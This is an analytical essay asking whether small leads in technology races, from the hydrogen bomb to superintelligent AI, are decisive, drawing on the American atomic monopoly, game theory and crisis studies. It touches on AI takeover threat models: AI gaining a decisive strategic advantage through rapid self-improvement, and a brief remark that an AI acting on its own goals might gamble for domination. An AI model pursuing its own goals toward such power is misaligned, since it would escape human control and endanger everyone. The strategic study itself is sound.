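# Are small leads in races for decisive technologies catastrophic?

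## What would make a small lead decisive or catastrophic?

In a technology race, states or companies compete to be first to develop a new capability, such as a weapon, a rocket or an artificial intelligence (AI) more able than any human. The runner-up usually loses some sales or prestige. But in a few races, people in power have believed that whoever came second, even by months, would be at the mercy of whoever came first. Some American officials believed this about the hydrogen bomb in 1949, and some advocates of an American AI programme now believe it about the AI race with China.

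After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, President Harry Truman's advisers disagreed over whether to respond with what they called a "superbomb", a hydrogen bomb of practically unlimited power. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, wrote to Truman that year in a letter published as *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*. He argued that if the Soviets got the superbomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain", while if the United States got it first, there was only "a chance" of avoiding it.

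Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee of the AI company OpenAI, made a similar claim in 2024 about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He argued in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that if AI systems rapidly improve themselves, "a lead of mere months could be decisive", even against a rival with nuclear weapons.

A gap of months is ordinary between determined rivals. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the leader's head start over its nearest follower in six technologies over which the superpowers competed. It was about 60 months for missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads, 49 for the atomic bomb, 36 for the hydrogen bomb, four each for satellites and intercontinental missiles, and one for human spaceflight.

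### Time, capability and stock

Those figures are leads in time, meaning how much later the follower reaches the same point as the leader. A lead in capability is how much better the leader's best system is than the follower's on a given day, and a lead in deployed stock is how many more working systems the leader has ready for use.

A fission bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atomic nuclei, of uranium or plutonium. A fusion bomb, or hydrogen bomb, joins light nuclei and needs a fission bomb to set it off. A kiloton of yield is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is that of a million tons. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons, while the first hydrogen bombs yielded megatons. The blast radius grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so a bomb with a thousand times the yield flattens about a hundred times the area.

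Suppose state A tests a 20-kiloton bomb in January and builds one a month from then on. State B tests a better, 40-kiloton design in September and builds three a month. At the end of September, A is eight months ahead and has nine bombs to B's three, while B leads twofold in capability per bomb. By the end of December each has twelve bombs, and B then pulls ahead. A remains eight months ahead throughout, but that fact is useless for predicting who would win a war the following spring.

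The value of a lead in time also depends on how capability grows. If both states build one bomb a month, an eight-month head start keeps the leader eight bombs ahead. It has eight when the follower has none, but 108 when the follower has 100, which is hardly a lead. If capability instead doubles at regular intervals, the leader stays 2^(L/d) times as capable as the follower, where L is the lead and d is the doubling time. If L and d are both eight months, the leader is always twice as capable. If d is one month, the same lead makes it 256 times as capable. A good deal of the disagreement about AI is about how long d is.

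### Catastrophe through defeat and catastrophe through racing

"Catastrophic" has two meanings in these arguments, and they need separate evidence. One is that a rival finishes first and has the loser at its mercy, which is what McMahon feared from a Soviet superbomb. The other is that the race itself causes a disaster, whether or not anyone wins, because haste leads to an accident or fear leads to a war.

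People who warn of defeat often concede the danger of racing. McMahon "thoroughly" agreed with the superbomb's opponents that "armaments races lead to war". Aschenbrenner wrote that a lead over China of two months, instead of a possible two years, would leave "no margin at all for safety". Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), likewise worried that competitors who want to be first may accept a higher risk to humanity's survival in order to go faster. Mateusz, in an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, worries about a first strike as well as loss of control over the AI itself. A state that expects to lose the race may start a preventive war, attacking now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Mateusz also fears that victory would concentrate power in a small ruling group. This is more like the danger of defeat than the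 danger of racing, except that the people at the winner's mercy would include its own citizens.

The risk of an accident or a war builds up over time. It is usually measured by a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a constant one per cent a year, the chance of at least one disaster in ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. For a rushed three-year race at five per cent a year, it is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3 per cent. Finishing sooner shortens the exposure, but in this example not by enough to offset the higher annual risk.

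One can argue for speeding up out of fear of defeat, or for slowing down out of fear of racing. McMahon and Aschenbrenner both still favored speed. Aschenbrenner's reason was that a leader far enough ahead can use part of the lead to work on safety. This works if the rival stays behind, but if the rival speeds up too, the leader may never get far enough ahead.

### What defeat requires

Bostrom calls an advantage big enough to bring about total defeat a "decisive strategic advantage". According to *Superintelligence*, as quoted by Mateusz, a project has one when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination".

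A decisive strategic advantage is a very high bar. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to install the governments it wanted. A state could gain bargaining power from a race, or become certain to win a war but only with terrible losses, and still not have a decisive strategic advantage. Such lesser advantages can hurt a rival badly, but they don't support the claim that all is lost. The bar also changes over time. The EA Forum (2020) entry on the term notes that a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

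A small lead can end in this kind of defeat only if four conditions hold. The lead must last or grow, and its holder must turn it into usable force in time. That force must be able to defeat what the loser already has, and the holder must be willing to use it.

**The lead must last or grow.** Diffusion, the spread of a technology from the leader to others by publication, imitation, purchase or theft, can erode a lead. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by Sam Roggeveen in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, expects Chinese laboratories to follow American ones closely even to superintelligence. Wang argues that unless superintelligence gives a decisive advantage at once, the United States may fail to keep a monopoly on it, as it did with the atomic bomb. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, published by AI Impacts, disputes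 a broader version of this view, which holds that one project is very unlikely to out-invent the rest of the world, that close followers will always exist, and that coalitions will form against the frontrunner.

Bostrom answers such doubts with a numerical example. Suppose an AI project needs nine months to get from human-level ability to the "crossover", the point at which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead gets there in month twelve, when its rival is in month six and still three months short of the crossover. The lead is still six months, but the gap in capability has become enormous. The example is sound, but the size of that gap depends on the assumption that progress is much faster after the crossover than before it.

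**The leader must turn the lead into usable force in time.** After a successful test, the leader still has to build weapons it can deliver. McMahon told Truman that by one estimate a superbomb would be light enough for a B-36 bomber to carry, which mattered because a bomb too heavy for any aircraft would be no threat. The leader needs enough weapons to disarm the follower, whereas the follower needs only enough to hit back. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead and needs 24 months after its first test to build a disarming force, while the follower needs six months after its own test to build a handful of bombs it can deliver. Counting from the leader's test, the follower can hit back from month 14, ten months before the leader is ready. Aschenbrenner avoids this delay in his scenario by supposing that the first superintelligent systems might be enough on their own, for instance by hacking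 an enemy's forces to disable them before anyone has built new weapons in quantity.

**That force must defeat what the loser already has.** Against a nuclear power, this means overcoming deterrence, which prevents an attack by threatening unbearable retaliation. When news of the Soviet test came out in 1949, Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of nuclear fission, compared the bomb to poison gas and said, "If both the United States and Russia have it, there will be no war" (quoted in American Heritage). The view that later became common, as the Carnegie Endowment (2015) describes it, is that any first use of nuclear weapons would carry a tremendous risk of massive strikes by both sides, and so of catastrophe for both.

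A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb an attack and still retaliate with devastating force, for example from submarines that the attacker cannot find. Against such a state, bigger bombs or more of them add little. The leader has to find and destroy the retaliatory force or stop it in flight. Both McMahon and Aschenbrenner saw this. McMahon reasoned that using half a dozen superbombs on industrial areas would free hundreds of fission bombs for the opponent's air and sea bases. Aschenbrenner imagines sensors that locate the quietest submarines, and swarms of tiny drones that sabotage missiles on the ground. Both arguments therefore depend on the new technology helping the leader disable the opponent's retaliatory force, which is difficult, and not just on being ahead.

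**The holder of the lead must be willing to use it.** The United States alone had atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union with them. In *Superintelligence 7*, a discussion hosted by KatjaGrace (2014), readers of Bostrom's book disagreed about whether it could have won. One thought that strikes on Soviet cities in the first year could have given America control of the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941–42, and that losing a few cities might only have led it to overrun the rest of Europe. Bostrom explains such restraint by saying that states dislike gambling with everything they have. A state will not normally stake all its territory on a ten per cent chance of a tenfold expansion, although it would break even on average. Bostrom adds that an AI acting on its own goals might not be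 so cautious.

Defeat requires all four conditions, so it is less likely than any one of them. If each has a 70 per cent chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of all four is 0.7⁴, or 24 per cent. These figures are invented, and one cause may determine whether several conditions hold. For example, AI that improves fast enough to keep its lead might also be good at designing weapons and finding submarines. Even a one-in-four chance of subjugation would be too high for a government to ignore.

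### Why both sides may race anyway

A government can act as if the four conditions hold without knowing whether they do. Two simple models from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describe what can follow. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome, and a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Below, states A and B each choose to restrain themselves or race, and each cell lists A's payoff first.

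In the prisoner's dilemma, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines it, a player does best by defecting (here, racing) while the other cooperates, second best if both cooperate, third best if both defect, and worst by cooperating while the other defects.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

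If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way, so each gets 2 when both could have had 3 by holding back. Mutual racing is the only Nash equilibrium. Trusting B would not change A's choice, because A gains by racing even if it is certain that B will hold back.

Repeating the game can help players cooperate. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times, and the pair did not always defect. John Nash, commenting on the experiment, noted that in a game with no fixed end, two players are in equilibrium if each cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. But the threat of retaliation works only while there are more rounds to come. In a winner-take-all race, where the first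 to finish gets nearly all the value, a player who cheats successfully may never face another round.

The other model is the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. In the philosopher Brian Skyrms's book *The Stag Hunt*, the sensible choice for each hunter depends on what he expects the other to do. Here, restraint corresponds to hunting the stag and racing to hunting the hare.

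| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Now there are two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both states prefer mutual restraint. But either state can still end up racing if it doubts that the other will hold back. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, A's expected payoff is 4p from restraint and 3 from racing, so A holds back only if p is above three quarters.

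Suppose A comes to believe that finishing second means ruin, and the payoff for restraining alone drops from 0 to −20. Restraint is now worth 4p − 20(1 − p), and it beats racing only if p is above 23/24, or about 96 per cent. This fear alone can start a race. Two states that each thought the other 90 per cent likely to hold back would both have held back under the old payoffs, but under the new ones they both race. If both states also came to value winning alone at more than 4, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and each would race however much it trusted the other.

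## Did the American atomic monopoly give decisive power?

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. This period is the closest historical test of the belief that the first country to get a revolutionary weapon has all others at its mercy. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), the physicist Herbert York put the gap between the first American and Soviet tests at four years and six weeks. If a lead that long did not give decisive power, a few months' lead in the same kind of weapon probably wouldn't have either.

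### Few bombs and fewer ways to deliver them

The United States had a long lead in time, but for most of the period its lead in deployed stockpile was tiny. The table compares the official count, from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993), with the higher figures in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

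| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Total yield in megatons | Bombs (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

Gartner's column is probably derived from the official count. Each figure is the midpoint between the official number for that year and the next, rounded up where necessary. The 110 for 1948, for example, is halfway between 50 and 170. *History of the Nuclear Stockpile* (Norris, Cochran and Arkin) dates the count of 13 to the end of June 1947, so Gartner's numbers are most likely estimates for each December. In either series, the United States had roughly 170 to 200 bombs when the Soviet Union tested its first, and had added about nine-tenths of them in the previous two years. The stockpile later peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Department of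 Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024).

The United States had far fewer atomic bombs than its military planners wanted. Within weeks of Hiroshima, the Army Air Forces estimated that it needed at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), published in American Diplomacy, quotes a witness who recalled that President Truman "looked grim and gray" when he learned the size of the stockpile in 1947. Planners at that time thought defeating the Soviet Union would take about 400 bombs.

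Even the 13 bombs of 1947 were mostly parts in storage. David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, visited the Los Alamos laboratory that January and came away believing it had one or two working bombs. *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, a dissertation chapter on the laboratory, describes other bottlenecks. Only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry the four-ton weapon. There were 46 at the end of the war, 23 in working order at the end of 1946, and 35 when the stock of bombs reached about 50. At that point the Air Force had 20 trained crews, and assembling 20 bombs would have taken about a month. Secrecy made these problems worse, because mechanics needed security clearances to modify the aircraft. By March 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission had approved 124 clearances and had a backlog of more than 3,200.

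The war plans of 1947 were correspondingly modest. According to Moody's official Air Force history, *Building a Strategic Air Force* (1995), one plan for the first months of a war assumed that the United States would not use the atomic bomb. A tentative atomic plan allowed for no more than one bomb a day, though eight could be saved up for a single day's attack. The planner who wrote it admitted that much of it was guesswork, because the organization that held the data on the bombs would not share it.

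That summer the planners estimated that crippling Soviet industry would mean destroying 49 cities, which would take 100 bombs. They expected to lose half the bombers on the way, so they asked for 200. With the same losses, the American stockpile would have put six or seven bombs on target in mid-1947, about 25 in mid-1948 and 85 in mid-1949. The United States was therefore approaching the force it thought it needed at about the time its monopoly ended.

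### What the planned attack would have achieved

Some airmen thought far less would be enough. Moody records that General George Kenney, the first head of Strategic Air Command, believed a prompt atomic offensive could settle a war in three weeks. An Air Force staff group argued that destroying only 20 key targets would either make the Soviet Union surrender or leave it too weak to avoid defeat.

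*Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort Resulting from the Strategic Air Offensive* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) examined the war plan then in force, which called for atomic attacks on 70 urban areas in about 30 days. The Secretary of Defense had wanted an evaluation, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff assigned it to six officers, two from each service, under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon. The officers assumed that every planned bomb would reach its target, because a separate study was looking at how many bombers would get through.

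On that generous assumption, the committee expected Soviet industrial capacity to fall by 30 to 40 per cent, though not permanently. Oil refining would suffer most, and aviation fuel would soon run short. As many as 2.7 million of the 28 million people in the target cities would die, and there would be another four million casualties. But the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously weaken its leaders' control. It would confirm to most Soviet citizens what their government had told them about foreign powers and "increase their will to fight".

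The Soviet army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, and would weaken only later, as fuel and equipment ran down. So although the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb, it could retaliate by occupying America's allies.

Harmon and colleagues still thought the bomb was the only means of doing rapid and serious damage to the Soviet war economy, and they wanted as many bombs as possible delivered as early as possible. The weakest part of their work is its forecast of Soviet morale. The Joint Chiefs accepted the report's conclusions in general but regarded this forecast as informed opinion that nobody could firmly test. One reason to doubt it is that Japan had surrendered within days of Nagasaki. But Japan had already lost its navy and most of its empire, while the Soviet Union in 1949 had the largest army in Europe and had recently survived a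 war that killed some 27 million of its people.

### What the monopoly bought in bargaining

Preble and Ruiz (*Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, 2026) distinguish deterrence from compellence, which means forcing an opponent to act or to stop. The monopoly's record on compellence is poor. In September 1945 the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, went to a meeting of foreign ministers in London hoping that the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with on Romania and Bulgaria, but the meeting ended without agreement. Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build a Soviet bomb. By early 1948 Moscow had turned the countries its army had occupied into satellites, and that February communists took power in Czechoslovakia. Mao Zedong's forces captured Beijing in early 1949, as York notes, months before the monopoly ended.

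The atomic monopoly did not prevent the Soviet Union from cutting the land routes to the western half of Berlin in June 1948, but its effect on the rest of the crisis is harder to judge. The American and British air forces supplied the city by air (Miller, *To Save a City*). The United States also sent B-29s to Britain as a signal, although these had not been modified to carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without having fired on the transport aircraft. The bomb may have helped to restrain him, but so may the prospect of another long war against the world's largest economy.

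The bomb probably helped the United States more as reassurance than as a threat. York writes that many Americans thought it made up for the much larger armies of the communist states. James Forrestal, the first Secretary of Defense, argued that the country could take certain risks as long as it could outproduce the world, control the sea and strike inland with atomic bombs. The United States could therefore keep its army small and spend money on rebuilding Western Europe. This was a real advantage, but it fell far short of decisive power over the Soviet Union.

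### Why nobody struck first

Several prominent people wanted to use the monopoly before it ran out. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a truly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to build atomic weapons. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. Winston Churchill, then in opposition, urged the West in 1948 to press for a settlement before Moscow had the bomb. The historian Gentile finds that the idea of preventive war became widespread among American military planners, but they often put it cryptically because it clashed with a strong national ideal of never striking first.

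The historian Marc Trachtenberg treated the idea most fully in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89), a study of American strategy from 1949 to 1954. He shows that more officials considered preventive war than earlier historians had supposed, and that some still did after the monopoly ended. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, publicly favored starting a war to secure peace, and the government disowned the remark. Days later the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for telling a newspaper that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. President Eisenhower privately wondered in 1953 whether a duty to future generations might require war at the best available moment, but his administration formally rejected preventive war the following year.

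Worry about a shrinking advantage could lead people to seek arms control rather than war. According to York, Lilienthal also complained that the country was relying on an asset that was quickly losing its value, and he wanted to use the remaining time to seek international control of weapons of mass destruction.

The United States rejected preventive war for practical as well as moral reasons. NSC 68, the main American strategy paper of April 1950, called a surprise attack repugnant. It also warned that such an attack would probably not make the Kremlin surrender and would leave Soviet forces able to dominate most of Europe and Asia. Harmon's committee had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier. Truman gave only the moral reason in public, calling preventive war a weapon of dictators.

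### Does having more weapons help in a crisis?

One case can't settle whether nuclear advantage brings bargaining power, so political scientists have compared many. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), Matthew Kroenig studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, recording each pair of opponents twice, once from each side, for a total of 52 observations. States with more warheads than their opponent achieved their basic aims 54 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for states with fewer. The difference remained when Kroenig allowed for conventional strength and for the way states select themselves into crises. He argues that a nuclear crisis is a contest in taking risks, and that the state that expects to suffer less in a war can take more of them.

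Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a different result in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, published the same year. They collected more than 200 threats, made between 1918 and 2001, in which a state demanded that another change its behavior or face military force. Threats by nuclear states worked about 20 per cent of the time, and threats by states without nuclear weapons about 32 per cent. Those rates could mislead because nuclear states may make harder demands, but Sechser and Fuhrmann also found no nuclear advantage after statistical adjustments. They argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory, and that using one to punish an opponent would have such serious consequences for the user that the threat is hard to believe.

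The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Kroenig counts a state as successful if it gets what it wants from a crisis, even if that is only keeping what it already had. Sechser and Fuhrmann count only demands for change. A larger arsenal could help a state keep what it has without helping it take more. Kroenig's 52 observations also count each of 26 pairs of states twice, and those pairs come from only 20 crises, so recoding a few outcomes could change his result.

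Preble and Ruiz object to the whole method. They examined the records of four crises that advocates of superiority often cite, including the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the war between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999. They conclude that leaders did not feel that superiority gave them leverage, and that advocates leave out concessions by the stronger side, such as President Kennedy's secret agreement to remove American missiles from Turkey during the Cuban crisis. This is good evidence against treating warhead counts as the cause of the outcome. The counts may still have had an effect, since Soviet leaders knew they had fewer weapons when they made their own choices.

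Even if Kroenig is right, the benefit of having more deployed nuclear weapons than a rival is a better chance of getting one's way in a particular dispute. Neither study measured whether a state gains anything from testing a weapon some months before its rival.

### The other races

The monopoly was the second longest of the six leads in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The table compares his intervals with the dates of comparable milestones, and the two do not always match. Norris and colleagues date the first American deployment of multiple warheads to mid-1970.

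| Technology | Bostrom's lead (months) | First state | Second state | Lead by these dates (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles with several separately aimed warheads | 60 | United States, deployed mid-1970 | Soviet Union, deployed about 1975 | about 60 |
| Atomic bomb | 49 | United States, tested July 1945 | Soviet Union, tested August 1949 | 49 |
| Hydrogen bomb | 36 | United States, tested November 1952 | Soviet Union, tested November 1955 | 36 |
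| Satellite | 4 | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 | Soviet Union, full-range flight August 1957 | United States, full-range flight November 1958 | 15 |
| Human spaceflight | 1 | Soviet Union, in orbit April 1961 | United States, in orbit February 1962 | 10 |

The length of a lead depends heavily on the milestone chosen. The lead in human spaceflight is one month if a brief flight into space counts and ten months if the astronaut has to orbit the Earth. The hydrogen bomb lead would fall from 36 months to nine if a less powerful Soviet design from 1953 counted.

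None of these leads let the winner dominate the loser. The Soviet Union was first with the intercontinental missile but had very few of them when the United States caught up. The table can't show that leads of up to five years are harmless, because all six races were between the same two countries, and both sides already had atomic bombs to deter an attack in every race except the one for the atomic bomb itself.

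### Too few bombs, or too much restraint?

Someone who believes that small leads can be decisive can reply that the monopoly failed to give decisive power only because the United States had so few bombs and was unwilling to use them. On this view, a country with plenty of weapons and fewer scruples would have won.

The reply is partly right about the shortage of bombs, which bears on whether a leader can turn its lead into usable force in time. Nine bombs could not have defeated the Soviet Union in 1946, whatever Truman had wanted. The Harmon committee found that the Soviet Union would not surrender if attacked with the number of bombs in the 1949 plan, but said that a much larger number would need a new evaluation. By the Department of Energy's count, the United States had 1,169 bombs in 1953, nearly seven times the 1949 figure. An arsenal of that size might well have been decisive against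 a country with no bombs, but by then the Soviet Union had been a nuclear power for four years.

Building bombs faster would have helped, and the shortage was partly a choice. Many scientists left Los Alamos after the war, Congress and Truman held down military budgets, and an Air Force board advised in October 1945 that the bomb did not warrant a material change in the service's size or organization. The shortage also had physical causes. Hanford's plutonium reactors were deteriorating, and scientists did not learn how to get larger yields from less material until the weapon tests of spring 1948. A government determined to exploit its monopoly could have had more bombs by 1948, though nobody can say how many more.

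American restraint was real, but it was not independent of the military facts, since officials who recoiled from a surprise attack also doubted that it would work. A ruthless president in mid-1949 could have ordered the attack that Harmon's committee evaluated. By the committee's estimate, he would have killed up to 2.7 million people and then faced a Soviet advance across Western Europe. That outcome depends on whether the leader's force can defeat the forces its rival already has, and neither more ruthlessness nor a longer lead in time would have removed the Soviet army.

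No country has ever had a monopoly on nuclear weapons, a thousand bombs and the will to use them, so the American monopoly does not show that such a country would have failed to gain decisive power. It is stronger evidence about short leads. If the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in January 1946, six months after the United States, the Americans would have had between two and nine bombs at the time.

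## Why did American officials fear a Soviet lead in the hydrogen bomb?

President Truman announced on 23 September 1949 that the Soviet Union had set off an atomic explosion, and on 31 January 1950 that the United States would work on a hydrogen bomb. In the four months between, a few officials and scientists argued in secret about what would happen if the Soviets got the hydrogen bomb first. The American atomic monopoly had just ended without giving the United States decisive power, but the hydrogen bomb's advocates still believed that a Soviet monopoly on it could ruin the United States.

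McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, described the push for the hydrogen bomb in The New York Review of Books in 1982. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, made the first recorded proposal on 5 October. He urged his fellow commissioners to commit as much money and talent as the first atomic bomb had taken, if necessary, because that was "the way to stay ahead". The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez and Senator McMahon soon argued for the same thing. Teller had been the leading advocate for years, but York notes in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that seven years of low-priority theoretical work had produced no practical result.

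Strauss asked the commission to consult its General Advisory Committee, nine scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war. Eight of them, including the physicists Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi and Harvard's president, James Conant, met on 29 and 30 October. None would endorse a high-priority programme to build the superbomb. They did want more fissionable material, more atomic weapons for battlefield use, and a test of the "booster", which uses a little fusion to make a fission bomb more efficient.

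### What the weapon could do

In the design that the General Advisory Committee (1949) described, a fission bomb would ignite tritium, a rare form of hydrogen made in reactors. The tritium would then ignite deuterium, a form of hydrogen that is cheap to separate from water. Nobody knew whether this would work, and finding out would take at least one full test and possibly many. The committee still gave a concerted effort a "better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years. Some people later accused Oppenheimer and his colleagues of being too pessimistic because they disliked the bomb. York replies that the estimate could hardly have been more optimistic given what anyone knew in 1949.

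If the deuterium burned at all, adding more would make a bigger explosion, so only the means of delivery limited the bomb's size. But the damage would grow more slowly than the energy. The committee's majority expected 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an existing atomic bomb but only 20 to 100 times the area of destruction, which fits the rule that blast radius grows with the cube root of energy. A superbomb that cost more than 20 to 100 fission bombs would therefore destroy less area for the money. The committee could not say whether a superbomb would cost more or less than fission bombs for the same area destroyed, and thought that smaller superbombs had no chance of being economical.

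One drawback of a hydrogen bomb programme was that making tritium for it would reduce plutonium production. A neutron in a reactor can make either one atom of tritium or one of plutonium, and the plutonium atom is about 80 times as heavy. Making 80 grams of tritium would therefore use neutrons that could have made more than six kilograms of plutonium, about as much as the Nagasaki bomb contained. In *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, a memorandum on behalf of all five commissioners, Lilienthal (1949) warned Truman that a superbomb programme might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy by 1956.

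In response, McMahon estimated that development would cost $200 million to $300 million, less than a sixth of the cost of the wartime bomb project. He also doubted that the country would soon build the extra reactors without a superbomb programme to justify them. If he was right, the programme would sacrifice little plutonium. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) expected large hydrogen bombs to make better use of ore and factories than fission bombs did. Neither side could prove its case on cost without a working design, and cost was not their main disagreement.

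### What if the Soviets built it anyway?

The committee split over what the United States should promise. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, argued in a majority annex that nobody should ever produce a superbomb and that the United States should give it up unconditionally. Fermi and Rabi condemned the weapon even more harshly in a separate annex, as "necessarily an evil thing", but they combined an American renunciation with an invitation to other countries to pledge the same. The committee's report describes this position as a commitment conditional on the Soviet response.

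Both annexes discussed the possibility that the Soviets would pursue a superbomb. The majority wrote that an American programme would not deter them from trying, and that if they used a superbomb, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with a superbomb of its own. Fermi and Rabi agreed about retaliation and added that a foreign programme advanced enough to lead to a test would very probably be detectable, even without inspectors.

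McMahon thought the claim about retaliation was plainly wrong. He calculated that it would take about 23 fission bombs to match a superbomb that destroyed 150 square miles, and about 143 to match one that destroyed 1,000. By that measure, the entire American stockpile of 1949, about 170 bombs, could have destroyed only slightly more area than one of the larger superbombs.

However, retaliation only has to threaten more damage than the attacker will accept, even if it would destroy a smaller area than the attack. By McMahon's own figures, Moscow covered about 120 square miles and Leningrad about 110, so some 35 fission bombs could have destroyed both. If half the bombers failed to get through, 70 bombs would have been enough. McMahon replied that a superbomb could miss by ten miles and still destroy its target, that one aircraft could do the work of many, and that there were other large targets,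 such as oil fields, fleets and armies in the field. These are real military advantages, but they don't show that a Soviet leader could have ignored the loss of the country's two main cities.

McMahon's better argument was that superbombs would free fission bombs to hit the victim's bases. If such a surprise attack worked, the size of the victim's stockpile beforehand would not matter. But the attack required hundreds of fission bombs as well as half a dozen superbombs, and in late 1949 the Soviets had only just tested their first fission bomb. Getting the superbomb first would not by itself have given them the fission bombs they needed.

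McMahon also accused his opponents of contradicting themselves by arguing that fission bombs could do the same job while condemning the hydrogen bomb as a special evil. The two views are compatible, though, because once a few dozen fission bombs have wrecked Moscow, a bomb that burns 1,000 square miles around it adds little to the military result but kills a great many more people. McMahon saw no moral difference between one big explosion and many small ones that did equal damage. He asked what distinguished the Hiroshima bomb from the wartime air raids on Hamburg and Tokyo, which had also killed tens of thousands of people.

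Detection was harder to argue about because it depended on secret instruments. McMahon conceded that the blast of a full-sized superbomb would be detected, but he had heard that burnt tritium and deuterium would leave no trace that distant monitors could pick up. This objection was weak, because every design needed a fission bomb as a trigger, and the United States had just detected a Soviet fission bomb from afar. His stronger objection was that learning the Soviets nearly had the bomb would be of little use if the United States was by then too far behind to catch up.

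Whether the United States could have responded in time to a Soviet test depended on how long the Soviets would then have needed to build a usable weapon. When American officials planned their own first test in 1952, they expected the device to weigh about 80 tons and thought they would need about another 18 months to get a hydrogen bomb into the stockpile. If the Soviets faced a similar delay, detecting their test would have given the United States well over a year of warning, but it might still not have finished its own bomb in time.

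Henry Smyth, a physicist on the Atomic Energy Commission, doubted that superbombs would bring the United States much military advantage even if the Soviets built them. He preferred to decide against the weapon for now, partly because a decision to wait would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. But Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, argued that if the United States renounced the bomb and later changed its mind during a tense period, Moscow might see this as a sign of hostile intent.

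These judgements mattered more than guesses about whether the Soviets would hold back. In a stag hunt, a player who would lose little by holding back alone has little reason to fear the other's choice. The committee's majority thought the United States was in this position, so it could recommend restraint without trusting Stalin. McMahon thought that holding back alone meant defeat and perhaps annihilation, so he would have needed to be nearly certain of Soviet restraint before recommending that the United States hold back.

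### Blackmail and morale

American officials feared that the Soviet Union could benefit from having the only superbombs even without using them. According to York, the advocates thought that giving up the weapon would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. Gordon Dean, who with Strauss made up the commission's minority, told Truman that renouncing the weapon would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly, hurt morale at home and perhaps shake the confidence of America's friends in Western Europe. McMahon thought communism had lost prestige when capitalists built the first atomic bomb, and would more than regain it by building the first superbomb.

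The best-known statement of this fear is in the Joint Chiefs' memorandum of 23 November 1949, which said that Soviet possession of the weapon without American possession "would be intolerable". The Chiefs did not explain what the Soviets would do with their advantage. In a second memorandum, of January 1950, they argued that if the United States renounced the weapon, other countries might see this as a first step towards giving up all atomic weapons, and might realign themselves accordingly. The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, written that spring, warned that a Soviet lead in the hydrogen bomb would raise the risk of an attack on the United States or of much greater Soviet pressure on the free world.

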